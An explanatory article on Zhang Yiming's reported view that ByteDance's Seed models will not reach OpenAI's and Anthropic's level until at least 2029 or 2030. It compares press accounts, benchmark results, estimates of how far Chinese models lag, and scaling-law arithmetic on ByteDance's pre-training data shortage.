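# Zhang Yiming's 2029–2030 goal for ByteDance to match OpenAI and Anthropic

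## The November 2026 meeting and what Zhang Yiming said there

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Zhang Yiming, co-founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, had told its AI staff that ByteDance can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but will not reach their level until at least 2029 or 2030. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American frontier labs, meaning companies whose models are the most capable at a given time. Zhang reportedly also told the staff that ByteDance trains its Seed language models on far less data than these rivals use, and that the company should not rely too heavily on the outputs of other models.

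Bloomberg published its story on 11 November as "ByteDance Prepares Muse-Like Agent in Push to Close AI Gap", and The Japan Times also ran it. The fullest Chinese retelling is *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home). According to that article, Zhang spoke at a recent all-hands meeting for the AI team, attended by researchers, engineers and support staff, and unnamed people familiar with the meeting relayed his remarks. ByteDance has published no transcript, and the press accounts do not give the date of the meeting. The account of Zhang's remarks below therefore relies on the memory of people who were there or who heard from someone who was.

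### Zhang Yiming, ByteDance and Seed

ByteDance owns the short-video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Zhang, 43, no longer runs the company day to day. Liang Rubo took over as chief executive in 2021, and Techedt (2025) described Zhang as having stepped away from corporate roles while still steering strategy. That article was about Seed Edge, a ByteDance research programme aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), which Zhang reportedly backed.

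By 2026 Zhang's involvement had become more direct. IT之家 wrote that Zhang now spends a great deal of time shaping AI strategy behind the scenes, and credited Zhang with hiring Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, away from Google DeepMind in 2025. In September, TNW's *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* relayed another Bloomberg report that Zhang was personally overseeing a model that generates interactive 3D scenes for headsets. Zhang therefore spoke at the November meeting as a founder who picks the head of research and supervises individual projects but holds no executive post. The staff had good reason to take the remarks as direction, but they are not a commitment by ByteDance, and nobody at the company has formally endorsed the date.

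Zhang seldom speaks on such matters, even inside the company. 银杏科技's *这一次，张一鸣为何亲自发声？* ("Why is Zhang Yiming speaking up in person this time?"), a commentary from August 2026, treated it as unusual for the founder and chief executive to address the same subject at almost the same time. Zhang had told the Seed team to build models with patience and "delayed gratification", a phrase he has used about himself for ten years. Liang had told an all-hands meeting that the gap with the leading overseas models had widened somewhat, and that ByteDance should accept being behind for a while. Zhang's November remarks were consistent with what staff had already heard.

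Seed is ByteDance's AI research division, and the name also covers the models it builds. The division has about 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to IT之家, and works on language, image and video models as well as robotics. Its best-known product abroad is Seedance, a video generator.

Most people in China meet ByteDance's AI through Doubao, its consumer chatbot. Doubao had 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to a headline from the business outlet LatePost that 卜 links to in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测*. Fortune had earlier reported 157 million monthly users. A monthly count includes everyone who opens the app at least once that month, so a daily figure above an earlier monthly one means that Doubao grew a great deal in between.

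ByteDance can own China's most popular chatbot and still place itself three years or more behind, because user numbers depend on much besides the quality of the model. *张一鸣最新定调*, a commentary that the business site TMTPost (钛媒体) ran the day after Bloomberg's story, attributed Doubao's success mostly to skilled product work, a large advertising budget and traffic from Douyin, and denied that Seed's models are a generation ahead of those of Chinese rivals. That is a commentator's judgement, and Zhang's reported remarks include no such analysis.

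### How a language model is made

Zhang's complaint about data concerns one stage in making a language model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and the largest models have trillions.

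Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developers run the model over a huge body of data, and at each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token. It then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of that token. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on that token, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. By predicting text of every kind, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, so developers care a lot about the number and quality of their tokens.

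A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or agent by training it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether code runs. Distillation, which Zhang warned against, means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

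Zhang's target date is several generations of models away. According to OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, a brief on a Financial Times story about ByteDance's next large model, pre-training typically takes three to six months, with fine-tuning and release to follow if all goes well. About 26 months separate the November meeting from the start of 2029, enough for four to eight consecutive pre-training runs if no time is set aside for preparation or failures.

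### Two accounts of the same meeting

A day after Bloomberg's report, the Shanghai news site The Paper published a second account, *张一鸣谈字节AI* (范, 2026), which cited several informed people's descriptions of the meeting. The article credited "foreign media" only for a separate item about the size of Seed's next model, and so presented the rest as The Paper's own reporting. The two accounts compare as follows.

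| Subject | IT之家, after Bloomberg | 范, for The Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with OpenAI and Anthropic | ByteDance is able to | ByteDance is able to |
| Reaching their level | at least until 2029 or 2030 | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| Seed's pre-training data | several orders of magnitude smaller than that of the top US rivals | smaller than that of the top overseas companies |
| Distillation | ByteDance should not rely on it too much | only an earlier remark against using others' outputs |
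| An agent like Meta's Muse | launch planned within weeks | absent |
| Yardstick for ByteDance's models | absent | the international first tier |

The two versions agree on the ability to compete and on the date, but they differ on the data. IT之家's version says "several orders" of magnitude, which means at least a hundredfold difference if taken literally, whereas 范 wrote only that Seed's dataset is still too small by comparison. A smaller difference is that IT之家's version calls data *one of* the problems that most need attention, while 范's calls it *the* problem.

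The independence of the two reports is doubtful. 范's sentence dating ByteDance's ability to compete, including the quoted words "最早也要到2029年或2030年" ("not until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest"), matches a sentence in TMTPost's (钛媒体) commentary almost character for character. TMTPost published at 10:34 on 12 November and named Bloomberg as its source. The earliest time on record for The Paper's text is 15:05 that day, when the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) relayed it in *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). The Paper's reporter may have confirmed the story with people inside ByteDance and then borrowed a Chinese wording already in circulation, or The Paper may have published first and TMTPost borrowed from it. Either way, the matching words are not independent evidence for the phrase.

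The line about the first tier does point to separate sourcing. 范 wrote that ByteDance's large models should be measured against the international first tier, and the retellings of Bloomberg contain nothing similar. The softer claim about data could also come from another informant, or just from a more cautious editor. On balance, The Paper's report makes it more likely that Zhang spoke about competing, the date and data, but it adds little evidence about his exact words.

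Zhang's words were translated and summarised several times. He presumably spoke Chinese. Bloomberg's reporters wrote in English, IT之家 put the story back into Chinese, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026) then summarised IT之家 in English. The remark on distillation shows how the wording changed. IT之家 has Zhang saying that ByteDance should not rely on it *too much*. TMTPost's commentator wrote that the company should not rely on it at all, and called this a disciplinary rule. In TechNode's summary, Zhang urged the team to rely on it *less*, which implies that the team was already using it. These three versions of one remark describe different policies. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026), published on 6 August, reported that Zhang had already told Seed in July that it would not use distillation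 to improve its models.

According to IT之家, Zhang presented to staff a plan for an assistant with a role like that of Muse, the voice assistant Meta launched in September 2026, and ByteDance meant to release it within weeks. The retellings do not make clear whether Zhang gave that timing at the meeting or Bloomberg's reporters learned it separately. The French news site 24matins noted in *Le futur agent IA de ByteDance veut faire de l'ombre à Meta* (2026) that neither the product's name nor exactly how it worked had been made public. In September, 卜 had described a ByteDance assistant project, code-named Spell internally, that had been in testing since April. It is reasonable to suppose that this is the same product, but the November accounts do not link the two.

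Reporters supplied several details that have since become associated with Zhang, including the spending of up to $70 billion, the model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, and the verdict that Seed has yet to achieve a major breakthrough in language models. They also supplied the explanations for the date. 钛媒体's commentator wrote that the 2029 timetable follows from Seed's low starting point and its shortage of data, and read it as a measure of where the whole Chinese industry stands. Zhang may agree, but the attendees relayed a date and a worry about data with no stated link between them.

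### What ByteDance has said in its own name

24matins reported that ByteDance did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the November story. On 4 December, at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony in Beijing, Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training the company's large models, said that ByteDance was not at the very front. 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026), TMTPost's brief on the talk, reports that Zhu saw a gap with the frontier labs in head start, engineering experience and resources. Zhu also said that Chinese companies have less pre-training data and that ByteDance will not take the shortcut of distillation. 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, called it rare for the company to discuss its models in such detail.

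Zhu's talk is the best check on the November reports because the speaker is named and the audience came from outside the company. It supports their general account that ByteDance is behind, that data is part of the reason, and that the company wants to build its models without copying others. Zhu described a severalfold gap in the amount of data, which is far smaller than several orders of magnitude and closer to 范's mild version. TMTPost's brief gives no year for catching up, so the only sources for the 2029 or 2030 date are still unnamed.

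### A deadline, a forecast or an earliest date

The reported sentence could mean three things, each of which would require something different of ByteDance, though much of the commentary on the meeting treats the date as a plan.

If the date is a deadline, Zhang was asking the staff to match OpenAI and Anthropic by 2030 at the latest, so doing it in 2028 would be a success and doing it in 2032 would be a failure. If it is a forecast, Zhang was giving a best guess, and parity in either year would count against it. If it is an earliest possible date, Zhang was only ruling out anything sooner. Reaching parity in 2028 would then prove Zhang wrong, but reaching it in 2032, or never reaching it, would not.

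The wording of the reports suggests that Zhang gave 2029 or 2030 as the earliest date. IT之家 has "at least", 范 and TMTPost's commentator have "at the earliest", and 24matins wrote that it would probably be necessary to wait until at least 2029 or 2030. These reports are not independent, but they are in two languages and come from writers with different habits, and they all keep the qualifier. TechNode is the exception and presents the date as a forecast, writing that Zhang "estimated it would take until 2029 or 2030 to reach their level". But TechNode names IT之家 as its source, so it most likely dropped "at least" when it cut the story to three paragraphs. The choice of two years also fits this reading, because someone setting a deadline normally names one, while "2029 or 2030 at the earliest" suggests that Zhang was unsure even of the lower limit.

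What the leaders had been telling the staff since the summer also fits badly with a deadline. In August Liang had asked them to accept a short-term lag and keep working on the long term, as 银杏科技 reported, and Zhang had set patience against a passing place in the rankings. A fixed date for overtaking the leaders would have cut across that message. (A founder talking to staff may of course choose a distant date in order to take pressure off them, so the remark need not be Zhang's full private estimate.)

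The idea of a 2029–2030 goal came from how editors and commentators framed the story. IT之家 opens by saying that ByteDance aims to narrow the gap with the top American labs in about three years, which would be late 2029. A later sentence gives Zhang's view of when ByteDance could reach the leaders' level, and someone who has just read the opening will naturally read this as the target date. But narrowing the gap is a different aim from closing it, and a company can hold the first aim along with Zhang's view of the second. In the headlines, 第一财经 kept The Paper's original "2029 or 2030 at the earliest", but the science news site that reprinted 范's report cut this to "2029 at the earliest" and dropped Anthropic, so its headline can be read as a promise to catch OpenAI as early as 2029. By the end of 钛媒体's commentary, the date had become a "timetable". The phrase "2029–2030 goal" is convenient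 shorthand, but Zhang reportedly gave the staff an ambition with no end date and warned that achieving it would take until at least 2029 or 2030.

One ambiguity remains in all the versions. "Their level" could mean the level of OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, or the level they will have reached by 2029 or 2030. On the first meaning, ByteDance would still be about three years behind when it succeeded. 范's wording, about truly drawing level with frontier technology and measuring up to the first tier, fits the second meaning better. So does the claim that ByteDance can compete with these companies, since it would have to compete with their current products. The second goal is also much harder, because the level keeps rising while Seed works towards it.

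## The Seed models and where they stand today

ByteDance could match OpenAI and Anthropic in one respect and still trail them in another, so the reported date means little without a definition of "their level."

### What "matching" could mean

The strictest standard is same-date parity, meaning that ByteDance's best model scores as well as the best models OpenAI and Anthropic offer on the same day. A looser standard is a short lag, where ByteDance reaches a given score a few months after a frontier lab did. A company can keep a short lag for years without achieving same-date parity, because the leaders keep improving. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) as stuck in this kind of "perpetual catch-up".

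Long-task parity means equal success on work that would take a skilled person many hours. Models with nearly equal scores on short questions can still differ much more on long tasks, because errors accumulate. If a task has 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%.

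Commercial parity, meaning equal use or revenue, depends even less on test scores. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones. ByteDance does well by the commercial standard. *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S* (Gordon, 2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ranked Doubao fourth in its AI league table, behind OpenAI and Google. The article also cited media reports of $155 billion in revenue, but that figure covers the whole company, including TikTok and Douyin, and ByteDance does not publish its results.

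Zhang probably meant model capability. The Paper's account of the November meeting refers to frontier technology and the international first tier, and Zhang doesn't set a target for users or revenue in any of the accounts. A 7 August summary on DoNews' *字节Seed* page, which collects news about the division, describes Zhang as prioritizing the upper limit of intelligence over a short-term lead, with a focus on programming. That suggests he meant same-date parity or long-task parity. A short lag is harder to rule out, since a model three months behind the best could still count as first-tier.

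### From Seed1.8 to Seed2.1

Seed began 2026 with Seed1.8, a model meant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes it as using software tools and working in several steps. Its successor, Seed2.0, came out on 14 February in three sizes. TechNode reported that ByteDance compared the largest, Seed2.0 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

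Seed2.0 Pro performed close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in mathematics. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 94.2% on the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, against 97.5% for GPT-5.2 and 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also reached the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Seed2.0 Pro did worse on factual accuracy. On FactScore, which checks the individual claims in a model's writing against reference material, it scored 71.2, while the American models all scored above 90. ByteDance still called the model's resistance to making things up "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with that score. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it scored 36.0 against 72.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 scored only 36.8 on the same test, even though Zhang reportedly believes OpenAI has far more data, so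 a limited pre-training dataset may not explain Seed2.0 Pro's low score.

The Seed2.0 card acknowledges "considerable gaps with Claude in terms of coding" and a clear deficit against Gemini in obscure knowledge. ByteDance advertised prices about an order of magnitude below its rivals'. Claude Opus 4.5 did cost more than ten times as much per token as Seed2.0 Pro, but GPT-5.2 cost only about four times as much for input and six times as much for output.

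Seed2.1 followed on 23 June, in Pro and Turbo versions. The table gives some of the scores that ByteDance Seed published on the model's official page, *Seed2.1*.

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | specialist knowledge | 70.8 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| BeyondAIME | hard mathematics | 87.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| xDailyBench | office work | 61.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
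| NL2Repo-Bench | building a whole code repository | 47.0 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| SWE-Atlas | debugging | 35.2 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| WorldVQA | visual knowledge | 53.0 | 35.9 | 34.6 |
| BabyVision | basic visual perception | 73.7 | 22.2 | 55.9 |

The full list has ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, office work and coding. GPT-5.5 outscored Seed2.1 Pro on eight of them. Claude Opus 4.7 outscored it on six, including all four coding tests. Seed2.1 Pro outscored both models on all seven image tests that have scores for all three.

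A company's own table of results deserves some suspicion, since the company picks the tests and often runs them. The coding results are more believable because they include one that is unfavorable to Seed. Seed's researchers built NL2Repo-Bench to measure whether a model can write an entire software project from a description, and they published a result on it 11 points below Claude's. In February they had cited the same test as an example of their gap with Claude.

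In ByteDance's February scores, Seed2.0 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on SuperGPQA (68.7 against 67.9) and BeyondAIME (86.5 against 86.0). In its June scores, Seed2.1 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 1.9 points on SuperGPQA and by 4 on BeyondAIME. Seed had improved on both tests, but OpenAI had improved more. Two tests are a small sample, and ByteDance may have changed its test settings in between, but the results are consistent with what Liang told staff in August, that the gap had widened somewhat.

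In its launch announcement, *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), ByteDance Seed claimed the top score on GDPVal, a test of economically valuable professional tasks. It also admitted "room for improvement" on the most challenging open-ended tasks and on frontier research problems, which a model would need to handle to reach parity on long tasks. Unlike the February admission, which named specific tests and a specific rival, this one gives no figures.

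There is little outside evidence on Seed2.1. A preview version ranked eighth, with a score of 1539, on Code Arena's front-end leaderboard, where people judge web pages and interfaces built by models. Eighth is respectable, but the Seed2.0 card reports that page layout, styling and interface logic dominate the coding requests of ByteDance's customers, and it recommends giving these skills priority. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about debugging or designing a large system.

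By mid-November Seed2.1 was five months old and, according to TMTPost's commentary, still the latest major version. OpenRouter's *ByteDance Seed* listing also offers developers Seed2.1 Turbo for $0.50 per million input tokens, but Turbo belongs to the same generation. The rival models in ByteDance's June table had meanwhile gone out of date. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, two weeks before Seed2.1 appeared. By September the testing firm Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. In November it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Comparing Seed2.1 with GPT-5.5 therefore understates how far Seed is from matching its rivals' current models.

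### Seed among its Chinese rivals

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, has the strongest independently tested Chinese model. On the current version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 46 points to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 33 to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and 32 to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z AI. These scores are on a different scale from the September ones because the firm has since changed the tests. V4.1 Flash is DeepSeek's latest model but is fairly small, with 552 billion parameters compared with Kimi's 2.8 trillion. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 on the September version, when the leaders scored 53.

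That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it excludes both Seed2.1 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. ByteDance has released the weights of some models, such as Seed-OSS, but not of its leading ones. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and, according to Bloomberg, claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

ByteDance and Moonshot can be compared only roughly through their published test results, because the companies chose different tests and both had reason to pick flattering ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's list, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Seed2.1 Pro beat the older Claude Opus 4.7 on 11 of the 17 text and image tests where ByteDance gave scores for both. Kimi K3 therefore won a larger share of its tests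 against a newer Claude. In outside testing, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

Press reports describe Seed as behind its rivals. The Star's *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*, a Bloomberg story from September, described ByteDance as trying to catch up with Alibaba and Moonshot in language models. IT之家 wrote in November that Seed had never had a language model among the top group on the main global leaderboards. ByteDance's own product choices suggest much the same. A news item carried by TMTPost on 12 November reported that Doubao Work had added Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro and other models. This suggests that some of ByteDance's customers want Moonshot's model, though it isn't an admission that Seed is behind, since software companies often offer a choice of models.

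Seed2.1 is probably weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro as a language model. How it compares with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models is less certain, because no independent ranking that covers them all has settled the question.

### How long the lag is

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag behind the frontier in time. They take the score of the follower's model and count the days from when a frontier model first reached that score to when the follower's model was released.

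*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this idea to models from 2024 to 2026. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Artificial Analysis also tracks open-weight and proprietary models over time, using a Progress Index based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one.

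Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own combined index. The gap in score averaged eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These averages imply that the frontier has been rising by roughly two points a month. If it rose twice as fast, a four-month lag would correspond to a 16-point gap, so the gap in ability can change even if the lag stays the same.

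On long tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag amounts to a factor of about 1.74 (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours.

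The lag is longer in some fields. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

A hard engineering test shows a larger score gap than the general indexes do. In sudo L7, which Surge AI publishes alongside its *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax agents, models work through 60 tasks in unfamiliar software systems and must choose designs and notice hidden risks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 33.9%, and both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 16.7%. Part of this gap reflects Anthropic's particular strength in coding, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%. But Anthropic is one of the two companies Zhang named, and DoNews reported in August that ByteDance is focusing on programming.

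Every estimate of the lag depends on the choice of benchmarks. As models improve, they all approach full marks on an old benchmark, and the lag seems to vanish. To address this, the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history into eras and judged each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. The estimates also count only released models, so the true lag is longer if a frontier lab is keeping a stronger model for internal use.

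These figures are for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, not for Seed. Seed2.1 probably trails the best of those models. ByteDance's own tables allow a rough comparison with Google. In June, Seed2.1 Pro scored 70.8 on SuperGPQA, below the 73.8 listed for Gemini 3 Pro in the Seed2.0 card. Gemini 3 Pro was already available when Seed2.0 came out in February, so Seed was more than four months behind on that test, though it had no lag on the image tests.

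These estimates make it more likely that by "their level" Zhang meant the level OpenAI and Anthropic will have reached by 2029 or 2030. If the best Chinese models trail by three to seven months, a Chinese company should match the frontier of November 2026 some time in 2027. Seed might need longer than Moonshot, but Zhang is unlikely to have given 2029 as the earliest date if he meant the 2026 frontier. If he meant the later level, ByteDance could need three years or more despite a lag of only a few months today, because it would have to eliminate the lag.

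### Video, where ByteDance already leads

ByteDance is much stronger in video. Its Seedance 2.0 ranked in the top two on the video leaderboards of both Arena AI and Artificial Analysis, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. It generates clips of up to 30 seconds with sound, which users can extend, and accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). A hands-on test in 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* found the videos longer and steadier than before but still lacking in detail. In November, while the language models stayed at version 2.1, ByteDance added a version of Seedance 2.5 that is twice as fast and costs about 34% less, 杨 (2026) reported in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*.

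TMTPost's commentator concluded that ByteDance does not need to wait for 2029 in video, because it already leads the field. The rankings support much of that, but ByteDance leads partly because OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. The more relevant competitors are Google and the Chinese company Kuaishou. Gordon wrote that Kuaishou's Kling video service had at times been the best in the world. Leading these two companies in video would not put ByteDance level with OpenAI and Anthropic in the sense Zhang seems to have meant.

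The spatial video model that Zhang reportedly oversees would extend this strength. It builds on Seedance and would generate scenes that respond to the voice or movements of someone wearing a headset from Pico, ByteDance's hardware business. One of Bloomberg's sources put the delay at about 0.05 seconds, or about one frame at 20 frames per second. Unlike Seedance, the model would have to generate video in real time, without knowing the user's next action in advance.

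Such a system is a world model, which has to learn how an environment behaves well enough to show the effects of a user's actions. ByteDance's lead in ordinary video does not guarantee a lead in world models. TNW, citing the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, reported that internal tests early in 2026 put ByteDance about 10% behind the best world models, and that the company was spending three to four times as much as its rivals on data for them. Bloomberg's sources expected a launch as early as October but warned that the date could change.

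Douyin and TikTok give ByteDance an enormous supply of video, which helps to explain why it can be near the front in one field and behind in another. Video models learn from this supply how objects move, how light falls and how sound goes with action. Language models that also accept images and video can learn from it too. Seed2.1's scores fit this account. On OVOBench, which tests understanding of video as it streams, the Pro version scored 80.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.1. The scores do not prove that the video supply was the cause, since ByteDance may also have put more research effort into vision.

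The same library is much less useful for training a text model. Developers can transcribe the speech, but people speak only about 150 words a minute, or some 12,000 tokens an hour. A trillion tokens would take more than 80 million hours of continuous talk, even before developers removed the music, repetition and small talk. Short videos also contain few complete computer programs, mathematical proofs or long technical documents. A model needs to learn from complete programs to build a whole software project, a task on which Seed2.1 Pro scored 11 points below Claude in ByteDance's own test.

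## The shortage of pre-training data

ByteDance's video library can do little to relieve the shortage of pre-training data that Zhang reportedly described in November. The two accounts of the meeting disagree on the size of the shortage. If ByteDance has a fifth of its rivals' data, it could plausibly buy or generate the rest within a few years, but if it has a thousandth, it would still need to acquire nearly all of it.

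### How large the gap is

The best public figures come from Zhu Wenjia's talk at the ByteDance scholarship ceremony. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, reported on the evening of 3 December that Zhu had spoken that day, so the later dates in other reports are probably publication dates. Zhu cited an industry guess that frontier labs now pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, and that at least half of this data is synthetic (generated by models). In the full speech, published by 王, Zhu called this a multiple of what Chinese companies use.

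If Seed's dataset were "several orders of magnitude" smaller, as in retellings of Bloomberg's story, it would hold at most 2T tokens, the amount Meta used to train Llama 2 in 2023. If it were three orders of magnitude smaller, it would hold 0.2T, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Chinese developers report much higher token counts in the model cards and technical reports of their open-weight models.

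| Model | Developer | Release | Pre-training tokens | 200T is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8T | 14 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36T | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5T | 13 |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | August 2025 | 12T | 17 |

These counts are one to two years old, while the 200T guess describes the end of 2026, so the table probably exaggerates the present gap. Alibaba, for example, doubled its count from 18T to 36T in the roughly seven months between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. ByteDance may well have used more data for its main models than for Seed-OSS, which is small, at 36 billion parameters. The published counts fit Zhu's wording but not Bloomberg's, because a gap of two orders of magnitude would mean that ByteDance trains its best models on about 2T tokens, a sixth of what it used for Seed-OSS.

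The phrase "orders of magnitude" may have come from translation. A Chinese speaker who said that Seed was "an order of magnitude" short would have been roughly right, judging by Seed-OSS, and English writers often use "orders of magnitude" loosely for any large difference. Zhang may also have meant a particular kind of data, such as records of programmers working with an AI tool, where the gap could be a hundredfold.

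The 200T figure is itself only a guess about companies that do not publish their token counts. Anthropic has since provided a way to check it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. The word "active" matters because most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. (Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time.) A model trained on 200T tokens with 10^26 operations could therefore have at most about 83 billion active parameters:

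10^26 / (6 × 2×10^14) ≈ 8.3×10^10

That is a reasonable size for a large mixture of experts, so 200T is possible. But a model trained on 200T tokens with only 2×10^25 operations could have at most 17 billion active parameters, which would be surprisingly few for a leading model. Some Claude models were probably trained on well under 200T tokens, in which case the gap with ByteDance is smaller than Zhu suggested.

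It is also unclear whether the guess counts distinct tokens or total training tokens, since Zhu spoke of the amount of pre-training data, which could mean either. Developers often train a model on their best text more than once, so a lab with 50T distinct tokens could train on 200T by going through them four times.

### What more data does for a model

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed how size and data limit a model separately in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

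L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third for finite data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

With these constants the data term is about 0.15 at 2T tokens, 0.08 at 20T and 0.04 at 200T. The size term is 0.034 for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 0.015 for one with 10 trillion, which is the upper end of what ByteDance is reportedly planning. Adding the terms gives these losses:

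| Parameters | 2T tokens | 20T tokens | 200T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.871 | 1.801 | 1.764 |
| 10 trillion | 1.853 | 1.783 | 1.746 |

The smaller model with 200T tokens does better than the larger one with 20T. At 20T tokens, making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.018. Training the smaller model on 53T tokens would give the same reduction with about a quarter of the computation. Without using the formula, Zhu likewise told the students that training a large model only makes sense with far more high-quality data.

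Differences of a few hundredths look trivial, but frontier labs spend years on them. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to 机器之心, the loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. (Losses on different texts are not comparable, so these numbers cannot go into the table.)

The table extrapolates a long way from an old fit. The largest model in the DeepMind experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and all the models were dense, meaning that they used every parameter to process every token. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original paper and got noticeably different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the data term falls to 0.066 at 2T tokens, 0.028 at 20T and 0.012 at 200T, while the size term hardly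 changes.

This weakens the case for blaming data. With the newer constants, a developer who starts from 1 trillion parameters and 20T tokens lowers the loss by 0.018 by making the model ten times larger, and by 0.016 by making the dataset ten times larger. At 2T tokens, data would still be a much bigger problem than model size. How seriously to take Zhang's complaint depends on the size of the gap. If Seed really had only a hundredth of its rivals' data, a larger model would be close to a waste of money. If it has something like 20T or 40T tokens, ByteDance has good reason to increase both.

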